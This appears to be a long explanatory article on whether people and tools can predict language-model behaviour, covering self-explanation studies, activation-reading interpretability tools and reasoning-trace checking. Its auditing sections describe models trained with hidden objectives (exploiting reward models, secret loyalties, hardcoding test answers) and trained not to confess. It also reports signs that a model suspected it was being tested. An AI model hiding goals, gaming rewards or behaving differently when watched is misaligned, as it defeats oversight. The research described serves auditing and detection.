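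NSG varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on the diabetes questions and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning observers would have predicted that model better without its explanations. The explanations also became less useful as the changed case moved further from the original, so an operator should expect less help with an unusual request than with a close variant of one she has already seen.

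The last column of the table shows the rate of explanations after which all five observers predicted wrongly, which the researchers call highly misleading. The rate was roughly 5% to 15%, depending on the model. Some of those observers would have been wrong without the explanation too, so the rate is an upper limit on how often the explanations caused these errors.

In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Continuing straight would hit a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside. Swerving would kill four women with the same occupations who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. A reader would expect the same choice after the men and women changed places, but GPT-5.2 then chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude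 Opus 4.5 made the same pair of choices and also justified the first by a rule against taking harmful action.

Only sex differed between the two questions, so it is the obvious cause. However, each model answered each question only once, and a model that chooses almost at random between equal outcomes would sometimes produce the same pattern. Asking each question repeatedly would help show which explanation is right. The researchers did this with two other models and found that random variation accounted for only a minor part of the prediction errors. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured values were about 35%.

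In a second case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a management job earned more than $50,000, and it called her occupation the dominant factor. When she was instead described as Black and divorced, the model reversed its prediction, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both details changed at once, this example doesn't show which one affected the prediction. Across the whole income dataset, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the central facts of a case, and that deliberately hiding bias explains little of the problem.

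### The observers were language models

The five observers were language models, not people (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). The three weaker observers gained 11 to 12 percentage points from explanations. The two stronger ones gained about 5, because they already predicted well without explanations.

The observers also all tended to expect too much change, which people may not do. When the model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from correcting this tendency.

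*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness. The researchers asked small open-weight language models to predict the output of text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as professions or emotions. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct category would have scored 50%. Observers that saw only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, apparently because they solved the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

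NSG subtracts the baseline, so such lucky agreement doesn't raise an explanation's score. But when the gain is near zero, the tester can't tell whether the explanation was uninformative or the observer ignored it. Poché and colleagues also replaced the category names with labels such as Class_1, which forces observers to use the explanations. The explanation that then scored highest only revealed which category each label stood for and contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

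All the questions in the 18-model test had two possible answers, and free text is harder to predict. Someone who knows that a model puts the key event into every news summary can predict that a summary about the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not the wording. For unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from ordinary models did not improve observers' predictions.

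### Sarkar's objection

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons a model gives for its answers should not count as explanations. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and produces a likely continuation of the conversation, just as it did for the answer. A true account of how the answer was produced would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or its activations at the time. According to Sarkar, the model cannot access any of these while it writes, so it cannot describe them. Asking for the answer and the reason in a single prompt does not solve this, because the two texts may influence each other but still don't describe the computation.

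Sarkar proposes the word "exoplanation" for a model's explanation of its own output, because the explanation stands outside the process it is supposed to describe. He contrasts it with methods such as LIME and SHAP, which calculate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. His main example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. The lawyer was asking about a fact, not about why the model wrote what it did, but he still treated a second output as a check on the first, which is the error that concerns Sarkar.

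Sarkar thinks self-explanations can still be useful, because they can supply arguments for and against an output and so prompt the user to think. He suggests that when a user asks for an explanation, the interface should show a notice that the model cannot explain its own behaviour, followed by these arguments. In the refund case, an argument against paying might lead the operator to check the delivery date, but it would not help her predict what the assistant will do with the next request.

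### What a model's own account adds

If self-explanations contained nothing specific to the model, an equally competent explanation by a different model should help observers just as much. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing the model's own explanation of each answer with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Each observer came from a different family than the model that wrote the explanation.

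| Family explained | NSG with own explanation | NSG with an outside model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped observers more than an outside model's did, even when the outside model was stronger. The employee from the first example shows how this can happen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also predicted that she would leave, but its explanation stressed that her salary was low and her post junior for someone with a degree. When she had more education and had been at the company longer, Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave, while GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when they saw its own explanation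 and wrongly when they saw the other model's.

This is evidence against the strongest reading of Sarkar's argument, that a self-explanation is no better a guide to the model than any other plausible text. But the advantage is small. If observers predict 72% of answers correctly without an explanation, a difference of 4.3 points in NSG amounts to about one more correct prediction in a hundred. Explanations from an outside model that had seen only the question and the answer gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the benefit came from a sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

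The advantage also does not prove that a model inspects its own computation. The same network writes both the answer and the explanation. If training has led it to weigh time at the company heavily, it may tend both to decide on that basis and to mention it when asked for reasons. The explanation would then help with prediction even though the model never examined how it reached the answer. Reasoning models can also draw on their written trace. The Gemma models, which write no such trace, still showed a small advantage. The researchers take this as evidence of introspection, but it could also arise because the same tendencies shape both the answer and the explanation.

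Sarkar's premise is open to dispute. Within one conversation, a language model normally reuses some of the internal numbers it computed for the earlier text, so information about how it reached an answer may still be available when it explains that answer. The swap experiment does not show whether the model uses this information to report accurately. Even if an operator accepts Sarkar's warning that the explanation does not show the mechanism behind the answer, they can still use it to predict, with some error, what the model will do in similar cases.

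### How people did on the same test

Even without an explanation, people who see a model answer one question infer what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected such inferences and found that they follow predictable patterns but don't always match what the models can do. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose to give them, because people trusted them where they were unreliable.

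Explanations might correct such expectations. Hong and Roth (2026) examined this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, giving 28 student volunteers the two-round test. The researchers chose 50 yes-or-no questions of general knowledge and made seven changed versions of each. For instance, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. A changed version asked whether they could if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. In the first round, the volunteers saw the original question and GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to the changed version and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The second round added GPT-4's explanation.

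| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Made a word such as "all" weaker or stronger | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
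| New question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall rise of two points corresponds to an NSG of about 5%. This rise could easily be due to chance, since Hong and Roth warn that their sample is too small to detect small effects reliably. When the question reversed an assumption, the volunteers were right less than half the time, even with the explanation.

Their average confidence meanwhile rose from 3.21 to 4.38, which on the study's scale is from roughly "moderately confident" to between "confident" and "very confident". They still got more than a third of the predictions wrong. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time, because every volunteer did the round without explanations first. Even so, the result fits Sarkar's fear of false confidence, since an operator who feels this sure of her forecast has less reason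 to run a check that would show it was wrong.

The volunteers' written comments help explain the small gain. Explanations worked when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. One volunteer read that some programmes provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many pupils are sure of getting lunch at school. Explanations that didn't mention the condition that had changed failed, and explanations could also distract. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the next answer.

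### Why model judges gained more

Hong and Roth gave a larger version of the test to two language models. Explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. These gains are not comparable with the two-point gain for people, because the models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while the volunteers had to choose yes or no.

Much of the models' gain in accuracy came from declining fewer questions. In one condition, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written. With explanations, its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, but the share of questions it answered also rose, from 75% to 91%. Among the questions it answered, accuracy rose from 84% to 89%, a gain of 5 points instead of 19. Even this comparison is inexact because the two percentages cover different sets of questions.

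On the questions both had answered, the model judges and the volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement on these yes-or-no questions. A developer who tests explanations on model observers therefore learns little about which predictions a human operator will get right.

### Predicting well with the wrong rule

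The weak result for people might reflect unfaithful explanations, since nobody knows exactly what determined GPT-4's answers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed that uncertainty by simulating the AI. Its 200 participants saw line charts that the simulated system sorted into two classes by the shape of one section. A coloured overlay marked the section that supposedly mattered. The overlay matched the decisive section completely for one group, and overlapped with it by 85%, 70% or 55% for the other three. Everyone practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the system's decisions on 20 more without feedback.

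Participants predicted less accurately with overlays that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. Accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct overlays, only some people predicted much better than chance, so making an explanation more faithful did not guarantee that readers could use it. An overlay shows which parts of the input the system relied on, but readers must work out the rule it applied. A written explanation that states the rule might therefore help them more.

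When Baer and colleagues asked what the system had used, some participants who had predicted its decisions accurately described the wrong pattern. They ran the same risk as the refund operator who forecasts from a tally of past mistakes. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor safeguard, because they tracked accuracy only in the group with fully correct overlays. To find out whether its operators understand the refund assistant, a shop would have to ask them for both a prediction and the rule behind it, then test them on cases where rival rules give different answers.

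## Do tools that read a model's internal activations improve those predictions?

The explanations in those tests were text written by a model, so they could leave out whatever drove its answer. Tools that read activations work from the model's internal numbers. They have sometimes helped investigators find a hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. But when investigators had to work out what would change a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained in, three leading tools gave no help beyond what they could get from reading the transcript.

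### From numbers to words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Suppose the refund operator wants to know what was happening inside the assistant when it wrote "approved".

A sparse autoencoder would give her a short list of labels. The autoencoder is a network that rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary it has learned. The features come without names, so a person or a language model looks at the texts in which a feature is strongest and gives it a label, such as "return policies" or "winter holidays". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label can fit one set of texts and fail on another.

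A natural-language autoencoder would give her a description made up of four or five short passages. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and describes it in English. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards a close match, which the researchers report as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

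$$FVE = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation, and 𝔼 is the mean over many cases. If always guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the rebuilt activations give an error of 30, FVE = 1 − 30/100 = 0.7. The researchers' autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

A sentence raises this score if it helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. The researchers first trained the verbaliser on ordinary summaries so that it would write readable English, but its descriptions still contain invented details. For a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

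An activation oracle would let the operator ask a question, such as which returns policy the assistant is applying. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept activations as part of their input. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add an activation, scaled to match the size of the oracle's own activation there. Their training used about a million examples, in which the oracles answered questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words just before or after a given activation.

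A drawback of asking a tool questions is that each question hints at a plausible answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted descriptions. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. Its answer could then be correct but contain nothing the operator couldn't have learned by reading the text herself.

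### Finding behaviour that researchers planted

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, and three of the four human teams discovered the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, by exploiting their known flaws. It produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

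Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tools that helped in earlier rounds of this game did so by leading investigators to the training data behind the behaviour. Few operators have that data, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an AI investigator that could not search the data. The investigator had to find the motive linking the model's habits. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with a natural-language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive.

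Activation oracles had similar success at uncovering secret words. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models, each trained to give users hints about a word without ever saying it. A single question to the oracle revealed the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained them not to confess. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents that described it, others from sample conversations that showed it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

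With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0% without looking inside the model. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. The five tools that read or altered activations helped on one group of models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

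Results were much better in some individual cases. With one version of a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With two of the tools that generated prompts, it found the scepticism in 15. In another case, the model's hidden habit was to write the expected test answers directly into its code. The autoencoder listed a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator saw this strong clue but asked general questions about coding puzzles and missed the habit.

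The task in all these games is to find what is odd about a model as a whole. An operator more often has one odd output and wants to know what in the request caused it and whether the next request will cause the same problem.

### How CHIVE finds and tests causes

*Would this change your answer?* asks the operator's kind of question about behaviour that nobody planted. Its four researchers had all worked on activation oracles, and three of them on natural-language autoencoders as well. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

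1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that decides whether any given answer shows the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An Opus agent proposes causes and tests them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit the model answers 30 more times, and a separate classifier applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
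4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers discard weakly supported cases.

In the study's main example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some animation code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2, it therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers. The agent's edits isolated the cause:

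| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed a and b | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Parameters renamed range and offset | 20% |
| Parameters renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Names kept, surrounding code removed | 93% |
| Names kept, comment added on what each one does | 73% |

Gemma had relied on the parameters' names, which suggest the limits of a range, instead of following the arithmetic. Someone who runs a coding assistant built on Gemma should therefore expect similar errors wherever a parameter's name doesn't match how the code uses it, and adding a comment won't reliably prevent them.

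### Three tools, no improvement

The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction test. Each item describes a behaviour, how often it occurs and one edit, then claims that the edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. True claims come from edits that changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false ones from edits that changed it by 15 or less. The false claims are not easy to spot because the investigating agent had considered each one promising enough to test.

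A predictor model read the transcript and gave the probability that the claim was true. It then did the same test with up to five calls to one of the three tools. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B:

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
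|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. There was room for improvement, since Opus judged only about 74% of the claims correctly from the transcript alone.

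The researchers tried to overturn this result in several ways, but none produced an improvement. They repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, and on the same model with its reasoning trace switched on. They allowed more and fewer tool calls, and showed the predictor more and fewer tokens. For short transcripts, they supplied the autoencoder's description of every token at once. They also removed the filters that had excluded vague or poorly controlled cases, and had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings.

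### Topics without causes

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. The researchers used a judge model to check this for the natural-language autoencoder on 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The judge found a description that stated the cause for only 3 claims (0.6%), and for only 1.2% when it read the descriptions of every token in the transcript.

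The descriptions often contained weaker hints, with at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding this information to the predictions made from the transcript raised AUROC by only 0.001.

The predictor did take the tools seriously. When the autoencoder changed Opus's answer, it moved it towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, while accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%. Two cases from earlier runs show how this happens:

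- Asked for a small model to power a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot write text at all. The proposed edit reminded it that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. None of the descriptions touched on the difference between models that can write and models that can't. The predictor concluded that the reminder would not help, and it was right.
- In a task about Twitch, a streaming site, the user named no channel and Gemma filled in "xqc". It had copied this from a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore decided that changing the default would make no difference, and it was wrong.

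The same pattern helps explain why these tools do better in auditing games. Training a model on a narrow behaviour tends to leave traces in its activations that are unrelated to the prompt. An investigator looking for a secret word can check which concepts are active in the model but absent from the conversation. That check would find nothing unusual in the code example, because "max" and "min" are both in the prompt. The predictor did not know how those names were linked to the error.

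The way natural-language autoencoders learn may add to the problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a scoring model to compare the true description of an activation with alternatives. The true description scored higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. It scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time when the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four claims made false, where guessing would give 50%. A description can therefore be specific enough to identify its activation and still be a poor guide to whether a particular sentence in it is true.

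Researchers disagree about whether more training increases or reduces false claims in these descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour, and proposed a training signal that limits the increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims but found that long training could lower scores on some auditing tests.

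### How far the negative result reaches

The two models in the main test have 27 billion and 8 billion parameters, making them much smaller than leading commercial models. The predictors were AI systems, and a person might use the same descriptions differently. The tools could only read activations. The researchers excluded methods that alter them because changing the model and watching the result would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast.

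In every case, someone could also find the cause by editing the prompt. Activation readers are most valuable where no such check exists, such as when a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Anthropic reports that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like everyday use, and in all eleven the signs became less frequent or stayed the same. This supports the measurement, although they advise using it only for comparisons, not as the probability that the model suspects a test.

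If the model does suspect it is being tested, that matters for predicting its behaviour, because good behaviour in a test might not carry over to work. But the tools didn't help in CHIVE, where their output could be checked, so an operator has less reason to rely on them for a suspicion that can't be checked.

Supporters also recommend these tools as a source of ideas to test by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

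The CHIVE researchers questioned how much the tool had contributed. They described this case and three similar ones to two older Claude models, without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the correct cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, an operator who is short of ideas can ask a chatbot for possible causes before paying for access to a model's internals.

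### Training a model to predict itself

Each CHIVE investigation also produces questions with known answers. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on about 37,000 to 40,000 of these questions each. Each model saw its own earlier answer and had to say whether a given edit would change its behaviour. After training, both models predicted the effects of unfamiliar edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the same transcript.

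The skill carried over to planted hints, which were not part of the training. In one test, users stated their opinion about who was at fault in a dispute, and the model was asked whether its verdict depended on that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The large model improved less in this test, going from never answering yes to answering yes in 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

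As far as the researchers could tell, this improvement did not come from introspection. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The large model's accuracy at saying when a hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%. The small model learned to cite the user's opinion as the cause about equally often whether the opinion had affected its answer (84% of cases) or not (82%). On ordinary prompts, the trained explanations helped weak observers predict the effect of an edit but made strong observers' predictions less accurate, because the explanations described specific experiments confidently and were often wrong.

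### Two studies of self-explanation, two results

Before this training, the models' explanations did not help observers. This seems to contradict *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which the explanations of all 18 models improved predictions. The CHIVE researchers suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. The use of AI observers and the inclusion of Qwen 3 models don't explain it, because both studies had these in common.

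The positive study mostly used records with a fixed set of fields, and usually only one or two fields changed. An explanation that lists the most important fields and the direction in which each pushes the decision therefore has a good chance of covering the change. CHIVE's prompts are often more than a thousand tokens long, and an edit can affect any part of them. An explanation of Gemma's error in terms of rounding would not help an observer predict the effect of renaming a parameter.

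CHIVE also selects behaviour because it is unexpected. In the positive study, most of the benefit came from a sensible account of the answer, which a different model could supply almost as well. Such an account is least useful when the model's behaviour isn't sensible, and a strong observer could have thought of the account without help. No experiment has separated these factors. Doing so would require giving the same observers explanations of both typical and strange behaviour, on both records and free text.

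The refund operator can therefore rely more on the assistant's reasons for routine decisions, which depend on a few known fields, than for the unusual decisions she most wants to understand.

### Editing the input

An operator who can rerun the system can test an edit instead of predicting its effect. Testing edits also exposes causes that are missing from a reasoning trace. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a short story, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and the reason in its trace was the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs.

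A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, not counting the cost of running the model under study. That is too much to spend on every refund, but little to spend on an error that happens forty times a day. Using Qwen3.5-397B as the investigator cut those fees by more than 90%. An operator with a single suspicion needs only one edit and a few dozen runs. She should work on a copy of the assistant that isn't connected to the payment system, because otherwise each run may send the customer another 180 euros.

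## Can people find the errors in a written chain of reasoning?

An operator who has no time for reruns can still read the reasoning trace, either to check whether the argument is sound or to work out how the model reached its answer. In experiments so far, people checked short arguments fairly well but did little better than chance at identifying which sentences had influenced the model.

Suppose the trace for the wrong refund has three steps: the machine arrived 45 days ago, the shop accepts returns for 60 days, and a refund is therefore due. The operator compares each step with the order record and the returns page and finds that the 60-day limit is wrong. This check works whether or not the three steps produced the decision, just as a teacher can mark a proof without knowing how the pupil thought of it.

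To predict the next decision, she needs to know what the assistant's answer depended on. The planted-hint experiments showed that a trace can omit a cause. Even when the trace includes the cause, she has to pick it out from the other sentences.

### Which sentence influenced which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can do this. They first had to establish the right answers. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved 15 school-level maths problems, and the researchers split the resulting traces into sentences. They then deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write a chosen later sentence again. If the new version had a different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced it:

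$$M(q, S) \not\approx M(q, S \setminus \{c\})$$

q is the maths problem, S is the list of sentences before the later one, and S ∖ {c} is that list without the deleted sentence c. M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation could not cause a difference. Another language model rated how similar the two versions were, and the researchers used only the clear cases at either end of the scale.

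Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions about which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace had influenced a later one. Each question showed the trace up to the later sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was the correct answer. As a hint, participants also saw how the later sentence would begin if the correct one were missing. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the best participant reached 48%. Neither a scientific education nor more time per question made a measurable difference.

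Agreement among participants did not reliably identify the right sentence either. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was right in 40% of cases according to the paper's results section, or 42% according to its abstract. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance, so something in Qwen's traces seems to have drawn participants to the wrong sentences.

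Two of the questions show the kind of mistake people made. In one, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The later sentence was "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." Most participants chose the earlier statement that Charleston has four times as many, but the right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep." The statement about Charleston contains information that clearly matters, but the trace repeated it just before the later sentence, so deleting the first copy had no effect. Overlapping causes also hid each other's effects when the operator tested the refund assistant's reasons.

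In the other question, the model worked out the price of 16 glasses and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most people chose the sentence that calculated the discount, but the one that mattered was the opening, "Okay, let's see," which gives no apparent reason to doubt the result. Without that opening, the model went straight to stating the total cost.

The 29% finding is narrower than it may seem because Levy and colleagues measured what changed the next sentence, and such a change need not alter the final answer. Some participants also recognised the right information but chose the wrong copy of it. Still, an operator who reads a trace to learn what influenced the model faces the same difficulty, because the text doesn't show which statements were redundant or which seemingly minor phrases had an effect.

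### Planted errors in six formats

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 volunteers, recruited in university classes, to find errors in reasoning written by GPT-5. The model attempted 140 arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and the researchers kept the 27 that it solved correctly in all six. For nine of these, they also made faulty versions, each with one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

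In the error task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some versions contained an error and others did not. For each version, participants picked the step they thought was wrong, chose "no error" or answered that they could not tell. At the end of the session, they named the format they found most helpful overall.

| Format | How it presents the reasoning | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms | Error located |
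|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No request for reasoning | 6% | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 60.0% (15 of 25) |
| Plain step-by-step text | One chain of steps | 22% | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 95.5% (21 of 22) |
| Self-consistency | Several chains and a majority vote | 0% | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 73.2% (30 of 41) |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 57.1% (12 of 21) |
| Least-to-Most | Smaller questions, answered in order | 22% | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 90.5% (19 of 21) |
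| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 52.2% (12 of 23) |

A response to a sound version counts as a false alarm if the participant picked a step as wrong or could not tell. The last column gives the share of correct picks among faulty versions in which the participant picked a step. Across all faulty versions, participants located the error in 21 of 24 cases (88%) with plain text and 12 of 24 (50%) with Plan-and-Solve.

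In every format, participants suspected an error in at least 92% of the faulty versions. The formats differed mainly in whether participants could locate the error. Even when they did, they didn't always understand it. They correctly identified the type of error for only 10 of the 21 errors they located in plain text, and for none of the 12 in Plan-and-Solve.

The votes only weakly support Lim and colleagues' conclusion that people prefer formats that serve them less well. Plan-and-Solve beat plain text by just 13 votes to 11, and plain text got the most votes, 16, for making wrong steps easiest to detect. The mismatch is clearer for Least-to-Most, which got the most votes for helping people evaluate a solution critically but had the highest rate of false alarms.

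The false alarm results also come from few cases. Plain text and Plan-and-Solve differ by three cases out of 26 each, which could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors is much harder to explain by chance, but it is based on only six faulty versions per format (nine for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts), so one unusually obvious or well-hidden error could shift a result considerably.

The participants also had an advantage over most operators because they saw the same problem six times and could compare a faulty version with a sound one. They checked a solution written out for the reader, with an average of 3.8 steps, rather than the reasoning GPT-5 had gone through before replying, which OpenAI does not reveal.

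### Traces with a hundred sentences

Traces from reasoning models can be far longer. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, examined 13 traces totaling 2,030 sentences, or about 156 each. More than half of the sentences contained a checkable claim. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

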